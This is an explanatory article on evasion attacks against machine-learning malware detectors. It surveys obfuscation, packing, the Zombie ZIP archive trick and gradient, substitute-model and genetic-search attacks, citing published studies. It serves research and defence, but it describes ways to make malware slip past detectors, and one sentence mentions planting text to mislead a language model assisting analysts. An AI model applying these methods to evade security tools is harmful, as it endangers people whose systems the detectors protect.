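# Evasion attacks on machine-learning malware detectors, and how they can cause denial of service

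## What is an evasion attack?

An evasion attack alters an input to an already trained machine-learning model so that the model misclassifies it. Researchers first studied such attacks on spam filters, and later on image recognition, network monitoring and malware detection. Malware is harmful software, such as viruses, spyware and ransomware. To evade a malware detector, an attacker alters a malicious program until the detector classifies it as harmless, while the program still does its damage. Similar alterations can make a harmless file look malicious, or make a file very slow to examine. The security system then interferes with legitimate work, which is called denial of service.

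Malware detectors began using machine learning because the older method, signature scanning, handles new malware poorly. A signature scanner compares each file with a database of identifiers from known malware, so it finds no match for a new program or an old one that has been changed enough. A machine-learning model instead learns from many past examples what malicious files tend to look like. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (Aryal, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) lists Windows Defender, Avast and Cylance among the products that use such models.

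### From file to verdict

A learned detector first turns a file *z* into a list of numbers, its features φ(*z*). A model *s* turns those features into a score, and the detector flags the file when the score reaches a threshold *t*, that is, when *s*(φ(*z*)) ≥ *t*. An evasion attack succeeds when the attacker finds another file *z′* that does the same harm as *z* but has *s*(φ(*z′*)) < *t*.

The model works in feature space, the space of numerical descriptions, but the attacker has to produce a real file, which belongs to what researchers call problem space. It is easy to write down a list of numbers that would get a low score, but much harder to build a working program that has those numbers, and the notation does not show this difficulty.

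Detectors differ mainly in what they take as input. Many rely on static analysis, which examines a program without running it, and on features that experts designed by hand. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018), the standard public example for Windows, provides features from 1.1 million files and code for extracting the same features from any other Windows program. The features fall into eight groups. Five come from parsing the file's structure: general facts such as its size, the header fields, the functions it imports from system libraries, the functions it exports, and the properties of its sections, the blocks of code and data that make up the program. The other three, which need no parsing, are a count of each byte value, a histogram that pairs byte values with the randomness of the data around them, and statistics on readable text such as web addresses. To turn the names of imported functions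 into numbers a model can use, the code hashes each name into one of 1,024 slots. The baseline model is a large set of decision trees, each fitted to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones.

*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to 3.2 million newer files in six formats, including Android apps and PDF documents, and lengthened the list of numbers from 2,381 to 2,568. The additions include 88 features that record errors and warnings during parsing, because malware modified after compilation often fails to parse cleanly. An attacker who carelessly edits a file to remove one trace can therefore leave another.

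The usual reference point for Android is Drebin, a detector that Daniel Arp and colleagues published in 2014. It analyzes an app's code and its manifest, the file in which the app declares its components and the permissions it requests. Each feature is one or zero, depending on whether the app contains a particular item, such as a permission request, a call to a sensitive function, or a network address. A linear model adds up the weights of the items present, which makes it easy to explain Drebin's verdicts and to see which additions would lower the score.

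Other detectors don't use hand-designed features. MalConv, a neural network, takes the raw bytes of the file and learns its own features during training. When Anderson and Roth compared the two approaches, their decision trees outperformed MalConv, even with the trees at default settings. Using raw bytes also gives an attacker many ways to change the score, since any byte the network reads can affect it, including bytes the program never uses.

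The alternative to static analysis is dynamic analysis, in which the defender runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and records its behaviour, such as the sequence of requests it makes to the operating system. Static analysis can catch a file before it runs, but no static method can decide every case correctly, because the general problem is undecidable. Which manipulations have an effect depends on whether the detector examines the file or its behaviour. *Wild Patterns*, a 2018 review of the field by Biggio and Roli, gives the example of an attacker who adds code that never executes, which may change a static detector's verdict but will not change the verdict of one that scores behaviour. A packer, which compresses or encrypts a program and restores it in memory when it runs, likewise changes the program's static features far more than its behaviour.

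### Two kinds of error, and the threshold between them

"Positive" usually means malicious, so a false negative is a malicious input that the detector passes as harmless, and a false positive is a harmless input that it flags as malicious. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) ties each error to a security goal. False negatives let attackers reach what the system protects, while false positives interfere with normal operation because the detector rejects legitimate inputs.

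Moving the threshold trades one error for the other, and vendors set it so that false positives are very rare, mostly because few of the files scanned are malicious. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports that *EMBER*'s original model detects more than 92.99% of malicious files at a false positive rate below 0.1%. If a company scans a million files, of which 100 are malicious, a detector with rates of 93% and 0.1% catches 93 of them and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so more than nine alarms in ten are wrong. Loosening the threshold to a 1% false positive rate would produce about 10,000 false alarms and at most seven more detections.

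The harm from each false alarm also depends on what happens next. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which monitors a computer, can block, quarantine or delete a file automatically, so a false positive may leave people without a program they need before anyone has read the alert. Barreno and colleagues warn that users who meet many such errors may lose confidence in the product and stop using it.

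Other things being equal, raising the threshold *t* to reduce false positives makes evasion easier, because an attacker doesn't have to lower a malicious file's score as much to get it below *t*. It also makes it harder for an attacker to cause false positives on purpose (induced false positives), because the attacker has to raise a harmless file's score more to get it blocked.

Reported detection rates deserve some caution because they depend on which files the test contains. In the original EMBER data, a file counted as malicious only if more than 40 antivirus vendors had flagged it on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many products at once, and as harmless only if none had. Anderson and Roth call the result a relatively easy dataset. Joyce and colleagues lowered the threshold to five products without known ties to one another. They also set aside 6,315 malicious files that every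 product on VirusTotal had missed at first. These files are evasive in the everyday sense, but it is unclear from the collection whether their makers were targeting learned models or had simply written something new.

### Evasion, poisoning and the attacker's aim

The most widely used taxonomy of attacks on learning systems comes from a group at Berkeley. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) introduced it, and a fuller version followed in 2010. Both versions classify attacks along three axes. The first is influence. A causative attack, now commonly called poisoning, alters the data from which a model learns, while an exploratory attack exploits the model without interfering with its training. Evasion attacks are exploratory. The second axis is the security violation. An integrity attack aims to get malicious inputs accepted, and an availability attack aims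 to make the system unusable for legitimate work. The third is specificity, which ranges from a single chosen target to any input that works.

Poisoning can require little access to the training data. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made the SpamBayes filter useless by controlling just 1% of its training messages, as described in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. An evasion attacker cannot alter the training data and must work against the model as it is. The two attacks overlap only when a detector retrains on the files it scans in use, because those files then become training data.

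Barreno and colleagues illustrate the first two axes with attacks on a spam filter:

| | Integrity attack | Availability attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Causative (poisoning)** | Innocent messages with the vocabulary of a planned spam campaign teach the filter to accept it | Spam padded with ordinary words teaches the filter to block normal mail |
| **Exploratory (model already trained)** | The spammer rewords a message until the filter passes it | The spammer forges the victim's address as sender, and bounced messages and angry replies bury the victim's inbox |

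The current taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), keeps much of this. It divides attacks by stage (training or deployment) and by the attacker's objective (availability, integrity or privacy). For models that classify or predict, it lists evasion under integrity. It lists several forms of poisoning under availability, along with energy-latency attacks, which feed a deployed model inputs that use far more time or energy than usual, also known as sponge examples.

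The two taxonomies differ on a case that is important for denial of service. Suppose an attacker alters a harmless file so that a trained detector blocks it. The Berkeley scheme classes this as an availability attack, because the detector refuses a legitimate input. It fits NIST's definition of an integrity attack, because the attacker has forced a deployed model to make a prediction of the attacker's choosing, even though the person who needed the file loses access to it. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, criticizes the overlap of attack methods across NIST's classes, which gives model poisoning alone three separate identifiers. The guide sorts attacks by technique and treats the damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability separately. That approach is more useful here, because evasion is a technique and denial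 of service is one of its possible results.

### How much the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the model's design and settings. A black-box attacker can submit inputs and see the outputs, either a score or only the final verdict, but knows little or nothing else. Vassilev and colleagues use "grey-box" for everything in between, such as an attacker who knows the features but not the trained model.

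White-box tests are unrealistic for most attackers, but they show how badly a detector can fail in the worst case. Aryal and colleagues note that black-box tests are closer to practice. Biggio and Roli object to calling these zero-knowledge attacks. Someone attacking a malware detector at least knows that it detects malware, and must have some idea whether it examines code or behaviour to know which changes to try. A detector is also harder to keep secret once it is on sale. Barreno and colleagues observed in 2006 that anyone with access to a publicly available detector can test an intrusion against it first, then expect the same result wherever the same classifier is used.

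### From spam filters to malware

In January 2004, at a spam conference at MIT, John Graham-Cumming showed how one learned spam filter could defeat another by learning which words to add to a message to get it past the second filter. Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues in the same year, and Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek soon after, studied this weakness more systematically in linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each word. For example, a hypothetical filter might block any message that scores 2 or more. If a sales pitch scores 5 and each ordinary word lowers the score by 0.5, adding seven ordinary words brings it down to 1.5, so the message passes and the reader can still follow the pitch. Lowd and Meek also devised a way to reverse-engineer a classifier by sending it queries, looking for the message that best served the spammer and would still be accepted.

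Vassilev and colleagues trace evasion back further, to a 1988 work by Michael Kearns and Ming Li. That seems a stretch, because Barreno and colleagues describe Kearns and Li as studying an adversary who controls part of the training examples, which is poisoning.

Spammers meanwhile misspelled suspicious words and padded messages with innocent ones. In 2005, according to Biggio and Roli, they began to put the text inside images, where text filters could not read it. Defenders responded with software that extracts text from images. Spammers then added visual noise to defeat it, and defenders trained classifiers on the appearance of the images.

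In 2013 Battista Biggio and colleagues showed that more complex, non-linear models were also vulnerable to such attacks, which many researchers had hoped they would resist. They treated evasion at test time, that is, after training, as an optimisation problem in which the attacker lowers the model's score as far as possible while staying within a limit on how much the input may change. By following the gradient, the direction in which the score falls fastest, they evaded linear models, support vector machines and neural networks. One of their test cases was the detection of malicious PDF files. Christian Szegedy and colleagues independently found much the same weakness in image-recognition networks and named these altered inputs adversarial examples.

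The image work became far more famous, so many papers date the whole field from 2014. Biggio and Roli call this a misconception. Results from images do not carry over to malware without further work, because an altered program has to run and still do what its author intended, while an altered picture only has to look right to a person. Attackers therefore often add material to a program without changing what is already there.

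### From evasion to denial of service

In 2010 the link between evasion and denial of service was largely hypothetical. Barreno and colleagues found few availability attacks on the learning part of a system after training, and suspected that an attacker who could not influence training would find easier ways to cause an outage. Their spam example, a forged sender address, needs no flaw in the classifier. They also sketched two possible attacks that involve such a flaw. An attacker could send intrusions that appear to come from a legitimate machine, so that an automatic defence cuts that machine off, or could send a spam filter large numbers of images that are slow to process. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, mention a third, in which junk data sets off so many false alarms that the operator switches the detector off.

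An attacker can use evasion to cause denial of service in four ways. The first is to make harmless files look malicious, so that the security system blocks or deletes things people need. The second is to overload the detector with inputs that are slow to process, or its analysts with more alerts than they can read. The third is to disguise flood traffic as ordinary traffic, so that a machine-learning network defence lets it through to the servers. The fourth is to build a file that stops the analysis before it produces a verdict.

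## What does obfuscation hide from a detector?

Obfuscation rewrites a program so that its purpose is harder to read while its behaviour stays the same. It is older than machine-learning detectors, and many software companies use it legitimately to protect trade secrets and prevent unlicensed copying. Malware authors use the same tools to get past signature scanners and slow down malware analysts. Whether obfuscation also defeats a learned detector depends on which evidence it removes and how much the detector relied on that evidence.

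### What each technique removes

The simplest techniques remove words. Renaming replaces the meaningful names of functions and variables with arbitrary ones. String encoding keeps text such as web addresses and file names scrambled until the program needs it. An analyst loses most of the hints about what the code is for, and a detector loses features such as EMBER's statistics on readable text. Neither technique can change names that the operating system has to recognise. For example, an Android app must still request permissions under their official names, so that part of Drebin's input survives. Even so, *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti et al., 2020) cites an earlier test, DroidChameleon, in which none of ten Android security products withstood common and simple transformations.

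Junk code adds instructions that don't affect the program's result but break up the instruction sequences that signatures match and some classifiers count. An opaque predicate adds a branch whose outcome the author knows in advance but which is hard to work out from the code. For instance, the product of two consecutive whole numbers is always even, so code that runs only if the product is odd will never run. An analysis tool that doesn't recognize this has to treat both branches as possible, and may spend time on code that never runs. Dynamic analysis mostly avoids this problem.

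Packing hides much more from static analysis. Most of the program's instructions, text and imports disappear from the file, which now holds a short unpacking routine and high-entropy data, which looks close to random. A simple packer such as UPX eventually puts the whole program in memory, where a defender who runs the file can capture it. The most complex packers reveal only one fragment at a time, sometimes a single instruction, so the whole program is never in memory at once.

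If the restoring routine is the same in every copy, a scanner can look for the routine instead. Polymorphic malware therefore changes both the routine and the encryption each time it spreads. *Virus Antivirus Coevolution*, an article from the 1990s, describes polymorphic viruses as the most complex class up to that time and attributes them partly to advances in antivirus software, which pushed virus writers to find new ways to hide their code. But the program inside stays the same, so a signature for it works again once the defender makes the file unpack itself.

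Metamorphic malware has no such constant core, because it rewrites its own code with each copy by substituting equivalent instructions, reordering them and adding junk. *Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) described an early form, a virus that inserts random statements between the necessary ones as it copies itself. Language models can now do similar rewriting. Metamorphism leaves mainly the program's behaviour for the defender to detect.

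Malware can also hide its behaviour by checking whether it is in a sandbox or otherwise being analysed, and exiting or doing something harmless if it is. The packers tELock and Armadillo, for example, stop running when they detect a debugger, a tool for stepping through a program. Aghakhani and colleagues point out that evading the sandbox can force a detector to fall back on static features, from which packing may already have removed the useful information.

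### Hiding evidence and lowering a score

Malware authors developed most of these techniques to defeat signatures and human readers, with no particular model in mind. Obfuscation changes the features φ(*z*), often a great deal, but does not necessarily lower the score *s*(φ(*z*)). The score may even rise if the model associates signs of obfuscation with malware. In an adversarial example, the attacker chooses a change because it lowers the score, whether or not it hides anything.

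In *Learning to Look Benign*, Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on lists of the system functions imported by each of 3,799 Windows programs. They then added imports typical of some kind of harmless software, such as office tools, to the lists of malicious programs, and removed none. Everything that had given the malware away was still there, but twenty extra imports cut the share of malware detected from 87.5% to 30%. Adding the same number of imports at random worked less well, so the choice of imports mattered as well as their number. Planting text in a file to mislead a language model that assists an analyst also works by adding material.

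An attacker can combine the two approaches by hiding a program and also shaping what remains visible. Many tools treat high entropy as a sign of packing, so the developers of Zeus, a family of banking malware, inserted selected bytes to keep entropy low. According to *The Road Less Traveled* (2025), Mantovani and colleagues found in 2020 that classifiers failed to recognise low-entropy packed files even when given other features.

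Aghakhani and colleagues modified packed malware to evade a classifier. They trained the classifier on equal numbers of harmless and malicious files, and packed half of the harmless files and all of the malicious ones. They then took the 2,494 malicious files that the classifier caught in testing and added byte sequences and text that were more common in harmless files, without affecting what the programs did. After an average of about 34 additions per file, 2,483 of the files escaped detection. The team had expected packed malware to be an easy target for this attack because the classifier relies on features that do not come from the program hidden by packing.

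### Do classifiers learn "packed" as a stand-in for "malicious"?

Packing is common in legitimate software as well as malware, so a detector that flagged every packed file would wrongly flag many harmless ones. Among files that one security vendor collected over three years, about 75% of the malicious ones and up to 50% of the harmless ones were packed. *ViPER* (2026) reports packing in 76.20% of 100,000 malicious files and 73.08% of 100,000 harmless ones, but its definition of "packed" includes installers, which probably raises the figure for harmless files. Such counts also depend on the tools used to recognise packing. One popular tool, PEiD, misses about 30% of packed files.

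Aghakhani and colleagues tested whether classifiers learn this shortcut. They assembled 50,724 Windows programs: 4,396 harmless and unpacked, 12,647 harmless and packed, and 33,681 malicious and packed. They then ran all of them through nine available packers and one of their own, producing another 341,444 files whose packer they knew. Their main classifier, a random forest (which takes a vote among many decision trees), used 56,543 static features.

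A classifier trained without any packed harmless files wrongly flagged 23.40% of packed harmless files, against 2.64% of unpacked ones. A harsher test divided the nine packers into two groups. In the training data, one group had packed all the harmless files and the other all the malicious files, and in the test data the groups were swapped. Accuracy was between 0.01% and 12.57%, far below the 50% that guessing would achieve, because the classifier had learned to label files by their packer.

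Both of those training sets were deliberately lopsided. Results were much better when harmless and malicious training files came from the same packers. Classifiers trained and tested on files from a single packer kept both error rates below 10%, whichever packer was used. They could not have treated packing as a sign of malware, because every file was packed in the same way.

The classifier could still tell the files apart because packers leave traces of the original program. UPX keeps one import from each library that the program used, and imports alone gave 89.11% accuracy on UPX files. Themida keeps the Rich header, a record of the tools that built the program, and that record alone gave 89.03%. These traces are useful, but they say little about what a program does, and they differ from packer to packer. The team therefore trained the classifier on eight packers and tested it on the ninth:

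| Packer left out of training | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|
| Petite | 5.16% | 4.47% |
| MPRESS | 5.43% | 4.53% |
| Themida | 6.21% | 3.29% |
| PELock | 7.30% | 3.74% |
| UPX | 11.21% | 4.34% |
| Obsidium | 17.42% | 3.32% |
| tElock | 43.65% | 2.02% |
| PECompact | 47.49% | 2.14% |
| kkrunchy | 83.06% | 2.50% |

The classifier missed few malicious files in any of these tests, so its errors on unfamiliar packers were mostly harmless programs flagged as malicious. With kkrunchy, this happened partly because the classifier relied on version information stored in the files, which kkrunchy strips out and the other packers usually keep.

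The classifier mostly made the opposite error when the team trained it on files from the nine packers and tested it on packed files collected from real use. It flagged only 7.27% of the harmless files but missed about 42% of the malicious ones. Since malware authors often write their own packers, this is probably the more realistic test of what an attacker gains from packing.

The team's own packer encrypts the entire program, leaving almost nothing for a static detector to examine. A classifier trained and tested on its output still reached 72.67% accuracy, but only because harmless programs in the collection tended to be larger. After the team removed file size and entropy and reselected the remaining features from a balanced set, accuracy fell to 50%. A static detector therefore can't distinguish malicious from harmless programs packed this way, and can only pass them all or block them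 all.

Commercial products made similar mistakes. In February 2019 the team submitted 6,000 harmless and 6,000 malicious files per packer to VirusTotal. They looked at six engines that their makers or VirusTotal described as using machine learning on static features. These engines flagged between 67% and 92% of the harmless files, depending on the engine and the packer. The team also packed 613 programs from a fresh installation of Windows 10 with Themida, and at least five of the six engines flagged 553 of them. The vendors may have improved their models since then. But researchers often use VirusTotal's verdicts to label training data, so such mistakes can pass into later detectors.

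*Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (2018) found that packing affects learned models and conventional antivirus products differently. After packing with UPX, one learned model's accuracy fell from 92.1% to 74.8% on harmless files, but only from 98.7% to 95.0% on malware. The antivirus products got worse at detecting malware, as one would expect if packing hid the signatures they scan for, except for one that improved, probably because it could unpack UPX files.

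*Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* (2023) compared malware families and found almost no correlation (0.015) between how common packing was in a family and how accurately a static classifier separated its members from harmless files. One explanation it offers is that some packers use encryption so weak that byte sequences remain distinctive after packing. This is good evidence that ordinary packing does not prevent a classifier from detecting malware. However, it does not show how the classifier treats packed harmless files, and the classifier may have learned to recognize traces of familiar packers.

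*Assessing the Impact of Packing on Machine Learning-Based Malware Detection* (Gibert, Totosis and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) describes the spread of malware, particularly through packing, as a significant challenge for static analysis. *Packing Induced Bias in Deep Learning Malware Classifiers* reports that deep-learning models performed well only on packers included in their training data.

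Balancing the training data removes the simplest shortcut, treating packed files as malicious, but a classifier may then find another. *Beyond the Wrapper* (Mohammed and Zhang, 2026) trained models on six mixtures of files from Aghakhani and colleagues' collection, each with a larger share of packed files among the harmless ones. For each model, the study fitted a small decision tree to imitate its verdicts, then looked up the tree's most important features in the files. When all harmless files were unpacked and all malicious ones packed, the top feature was usually a short byte sequence that a common compiler produces and packing conceals. Once the mixture included packed harmless files, the top features were fragments of digital certificates, because harmless files were more likely to carry a signature. This remained true even when every file was packed, so the models were in effect treating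 the lack of a signature, rather than packing, as a sign of malware.

Mohammed and Zhang estimate that 85–90% of the important features had nothing to do with malicious behaviour. That figure depends on their judgement of each feature and on how faithfully the small trees imitate the models. When they repeated the analysis on EMBER data, a single feature accounted for nearly all the importance in most runs, and it was a different one each time. A model made of 500 trees is unlikely to work that way, so the small trees probably oversimplified it. The change from compiler traces to certificates is more convincing because it appeared in two kinds of model.

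### Zombie ZIP: one file, two readings

Packing hides a program inside another program. An archive can also hide a program if the scanner interprets the archive differently from the software that opens it. The Zombie ZIP technique, made public in March 2026, relies on such a difference.

The header of a ZIP file records how the contents are compressed. *Analyzing "Zombie Zip" Files (CVE-2026-0866)* (Stevens, 2026) explains that the header of a Zombie ZIP marks compressed contents as uncompressed. An antivirus engine that relies on the header scans the compressed bytes without decompressing them and does not recognise the malware. A custom loader, which is a small program, can ignore the header, decompress the data and recover the malware. Christopher Aziz, who reported the technique, tried it on 51 engines through VirusTotal, and only one detected the malware, according to SC Media. Malwarebytes'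 *Zombie ZIP method can fool antivirus during the first scan* (2026) reports that around 60 of 63 products still missed it about a week after disclosure.

CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, first published Zombie ZIP as a vulnerability and advised vendors to check the declared compression method against the actual contents. Several security researchers disputed the label, and CERT/CC had retracted it by 24 March. The centre had believed that the standard tools in Windows and Linux could open these files while antivirus products could not. Further tests showed that the standard tools also rely on the header and stop with an error. CERT/CC now classes Zombie ZIP as an obfuscation method that crosses no security boundary. Cisco confirmed that its ClamAV scanner cannot scan such files, but regards this as a reason to harden the software rather than as a vulnerability.

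The retraction seems right, because an attacker needs a loader on the victim's computer before the archive is useful, and antivirus software can inspect the loader and perhaps the malware once it is unpacked. The technique mainly helps malware through a first scan, for instance at a mail server. It still leaves a gap in detection, and CERT/CC still advises vendors to consider alerting on malformed headers. A better classifier would not close the gap, because the scanner never extracts the hidden program's features. The scanner should instead check that the header matches the data, or treat files it cannot read properly as suspicious.

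### What the undecidability results prove

No detector can always distinguish a disguised virus from a harmless program. This has been known since the first academic work on viruses. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defines a virus as a program that modifies other programs to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. Suppose a checker *D* could examine any program *P* and always correctly return 1 if *P* is a virus and 0 if it is not. Someone could then write a program *C* that runs *D* on *C* and infects other programs only if the result is 0, so either result would be wrong.

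- If *D*(*C*) = 1, then *C* infects nothing, so it is not a virus and *D* is wrong.
- If *D*(*C*) = 0, then *C* infects other programs, so it is a virus and *D* is wrong again.

Such a checker therefore cannot exist. Cohen used a similar construction to show that no program can always decide whether two variants of a virus are equivalent. He also argued that observing behaviour does not avoid the problem. Some programs turn harmful only when they receive particular inputs, so a detector would have to recognise those inputs by their appearance, which raises the same problem again.

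In 1988, Leonard Adleman treated a virus as a computable function that transforms programs, and proved that the set of all viruses is "Π₂-complete". This makes exact detection harder than the halting problem, the undecidable question of whether a given program will ever stop. Even a hypothetical machine that could solve the halting problem could not identify every virus.

These proofs concern a checker that must give the right answer for every possible program. A learned detector scores every file it can process, so it must be wrong about some programs, but the proofs do not establish whether it errs on one in ten of the files people actually receive or one in a million. Cohen himself proposed accepting some false positives and false negatives in order to catch many viruses, and he noted that a suitable scheme can detect any particular virus. David Chess and Steve White later qualified the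 second point by describing a virus that no program can detect without error, though a detector that tolerates false positives can still catch it. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, likewise concludes that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" and that defenders should aim for methods that work well in practice.

In practice, a static detector often lacks the evidence to classify a program even when the program poses no paradox like *C*. The classifier of Aghakhani and colleagues did no better than guessing on ordinary programs that had been completely encrypted. Accepting some errors also helps the attacker. Cohen recognised in 1984 that if a detector raises an alarm only above some threshold, an attacker who knows the threshold can design a virus that stays below it.

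## How does an attacker find a change that fools a classifier?

An attacker trying to disguise a file can change it in many ways, but most changes have little effect on the detector's score, so the attacker has to search for a combination that works. An attacker who has a copy of the model can calculate which changes will help. Otherwise, the attacker has to learn from how the detector responds.

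### Evasion as an optimisation problem

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper first presented in 2013, write the problem in a form that many later attacks adopted:

> minimise *s*(*x′*) subject to *d*(*x*, *x′*) ≤ *B*

As before, *s* is the detector's score. The features of the original file, φ(*z*), are written as *x*, and those of the altered file as *x′*. The function *d* measures how far *x′* is from *x*, and *B* is the most change the attacker can accept. For a spam message, *d* might count the altered words, since changing too many would make the message unreadable.

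The formula minimizes the score, although any score below the threshold *t* would get the file through. This is because a defender could catch a file that only just passes by lowering the threshold slightly. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples have to be changed as little as possible, although research on images often looks for the smallest change that alters the verdict. A malware author rarely needs the file to resemble the original, because the victim has never seen the original. It still makes sense to limit the changes. Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2020) point out in *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* that a heavily altered file can stand out by something as simple as its size.

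With a linear model, an attacker can find the change by hand. Suppose a detector adds up a weight for each feature present and flags any file that scores above 0, and a malicious file scores 2.3. The attacker can add at most four features, and the four most negative weights available are −0.7, −0.6, −0.6 and −0.5. Adding these features one at a time lowers the score to 1.6, 1.0, 0.4 and then −0.1, so the file passes. With a limit of three additions, the attack would fail. Each weight stays the same whatever else the file contains, so the attacker can take the most negative weights in order without reconsidering earlier choices.

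Everything that gave the file its original score of 2.3 is still there. Removing some of it would also lower the score, but those features often belong to the part of the program that does the damage. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) explains that in an Android detector such as Drebin, changing a feature from zero to one means adding some code or a permission, while changing it from one to zero may mean deleting something the malware needs. Similarly, anyone can append a new version of a PDF document with extra objects, but removing an embedded object can corrupt the file. Many attacks therefore only add material, provided that the program still works afterwards. Some defenders respond with models whose score cannot fall when content is added to a file.

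### Following the gradient

In a non-linear model, the effect of adding a feature depends on what else is in the file. An attacker with a copy of the model can recalculate the effects after each change. The gradient ∇*s*(*x′*) lists how fast the score would rise with each feature at the current point, and the attacker takes a step of size η in the opposite direction:

> *x′* ← *x′* − η∇*s*(*x′*)

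If the step goes past the limit *B*, the attacker moves back to the edge of the permitted region. The attacker repeats these steps until the score stops falling. A file can't contain half a keyword, so when features are counts, the attacker makes the whole-number change that best matches the direction of the step.

This method can get stuck. The neural networks in the 2013 experiments used an S-shaped curve to turn an internal total into a score between 0 and 1, which puts the factor *s*(1 − *s*) into the gradient. The factor is 0.25 when the network is undecided (*s* = 0.5) but only about 0.001 when *s* = 0.999. When the network is almost certain that a file is malicious, small changes barely affect the score, and the search has little to follow. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards resemblance to known harmless files:

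> minimise *s*(*x′*) − λ*p*(*x′*)

The function *p* estimates how common files like *x′* are among harmless files, and λ sets the weight of this estimate. The extra term steers the search towards regions with many harmless files, where the detector's score tends to be low, but the search is less direct and may take more changes.

The team tried both versions on 500 malicious PDFs from a public archive called Contagio and 500 harmless ones from the web. They split the files at random five times, each time using half for training and half for testing. The detectors counted about 100 different keywords that label the objects inside a PDF. The attacker could add up to 50 keywords and remove none, and the team set every detector to a false positive rate of 0.5%. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that places its boundary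 to leave the widest margin between the two classes. A non-linear SVM took more additions to evade. Neural networks looked much more robust under plain gradient descent, mainly because the search stalled. Adding the resemblance term let the search continue, and many more files then evaded detection.

The experiment produced only lists of features. Biggio and colleagues considered it straightforward to produce PDFs with those features, but Xu, Qi and Evans objected in *Automatically Evading Classifiers* (2016) that the earlier work had not generated any evasive PDF malware. Park and Yener note in *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers* (2020) that many attacks on program classifiers also stop at a list of features.

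### Attacking a substitute

An attacker who can't obtain the model can train a substitute, find a change that fools the substitute, and hope that it also fools the real detector. When it does, researchers say the attack transfers. In the 2013 experiments, one simulated attacker knew the features and the type of classifier but had neither the training data nor the learned weights. This attacker trained a substitute on 100 PDFs, a fifth as many as were used to train the real detector, and labeled them with the real detector's outputs. The resulting attacks succeeded only slightly less often than those by an attacker with full knowledge of the detector.

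A substitute model also helps against detectors built from decision trees. Their scores change in jumps, so the attacker has no gradient to follow, but can train a smooth model to do the same job and attack that instead.

How much an attacker can learn about a real detector varies. *PDFrate*, an online service that classified PDFs, gave visitors an estimated probability that a file they submitted was malicious. *Practical Evasion of a Learning Based Classifier* used it as a case study. PDFrate's makers had also documented 135 of its 202 features. Other researchers rebuilt it using those features and the same training files, and according to Xu and colleagues, the copy performed almost as well as the original.

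Transfer is less reliable when the attacker knows less about the target. McFadden and colleagues altered Android malware to evade a substitute detector, then tested it on a target detector trained on different apps. When the two detectors used the same type of classifier and the same features, 59.4% of the malware evaded the target. Across all pairings of classifiers, feature sets and training periods, 43.3% did.

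### Genetic search

If the detector reveals its scores, an attacker doesn't need a substitute and can improve a file by trial and error. Xu and colleagues did this with a genetic search, which makes random variants of a file, keeps the best and alters them again. They attacked the rebuilt PDFrate, a random forest of 1,000 trees, and Hidost, a non-linear SVM that checks which of 6,087 structural paths occur in a PDF. Hidost's designers meant it to resist evasion, and in their own test the strongest attack they could think of raised the number of missed files only from 28 to 30 out of 5,000.

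In each generation, the search produced up to 48 variants of a malicious PDF by deleting objects, inserting objects from three harmless PDFs, or replacing one object with another. A sandbox then opened every variant in a PDF reader to check whether it still contacted the original's internet addresses. The search gave the lowest possible rating to variants that no longer did. For the rest, the rating against PDFrate was 0.5 minus the detector's score, so a variant rated above zero had evaded detection. The search ran for at most 20 generations, or 960 variants, per attempt on a file, and it reused sequences of edits that had worked on earlier files.

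It found evasive variants of all 500 test files against both detectors. Evading PDFrate took less than six days on one desktop computer, an average of 16 minutes per file, and evading Hidost took about five minutes per file. The sandbox accounted for most of that time. A single edit, inserting a page, got 155 of the 500 files past PDFrate, while others needed as many as 354 edits.

One file's score fell from 0.998 to 0.43 after the search inserted ordinary pages. The feature that mattered most was the number of fonts, which rose from 0 to 70. Most malicious PDFs in the training data had no text and therefore no fonts, so PDFrate had learned to associate a lack of fonts with malware. But an attacker can add text to a PDF without affecting the malware.

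The results also show that attackers can remove features as well as add them. Of the 2,859 variants that evaded Hidost, 761 only added features, 21 only removed them and 2,077 did both. Some of the removed objects were common in malware but not needed for it to run. For instance, one of PDFrate's features counted a keyword that usually accompanies scripts, but the PDF reader ran the scripts without it.

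Variants made to evade Hidost also evaded PDFrate for 388 of the 500 files, but variants made to evade PDFrate also evaded Hidost for only two. To evade Hidost, the search had to change a file's structure, which also changed the counts and positions that PDFrate uses. The changes that fooled PDFrate mostly did not affect the structural paths that Hidost uses.

The perfect success rate applies to a narrow selection of files. The team started with 10,980 malicious PDFs and kept those that showed network activity in its sandbox, survived being taken apart and rebuilt, and triggered both detectors. Even before any attack, Hidost missed almost two thirds of the 1,384 files that reached the last step, recognising only 502. The attacker also had unlimited access to scores from a detector that never changed. Xu and colleagues suggested that hiding the scores might make their method infeasible.

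Demetrio and colleagues applied genetic search to Windows programs and tried to reduce its cost. They attributed the large number of queries in earlier attacks to random edits, such as appending random bytes, which had no particular tendency to lower the score. Their method, GAMMA, adds content from harmless programs in places where the program never executes it, so the attacker doesn't need a sandbox test after every change. It minimises

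> *s*(φ(*z′*)) + λ*C*

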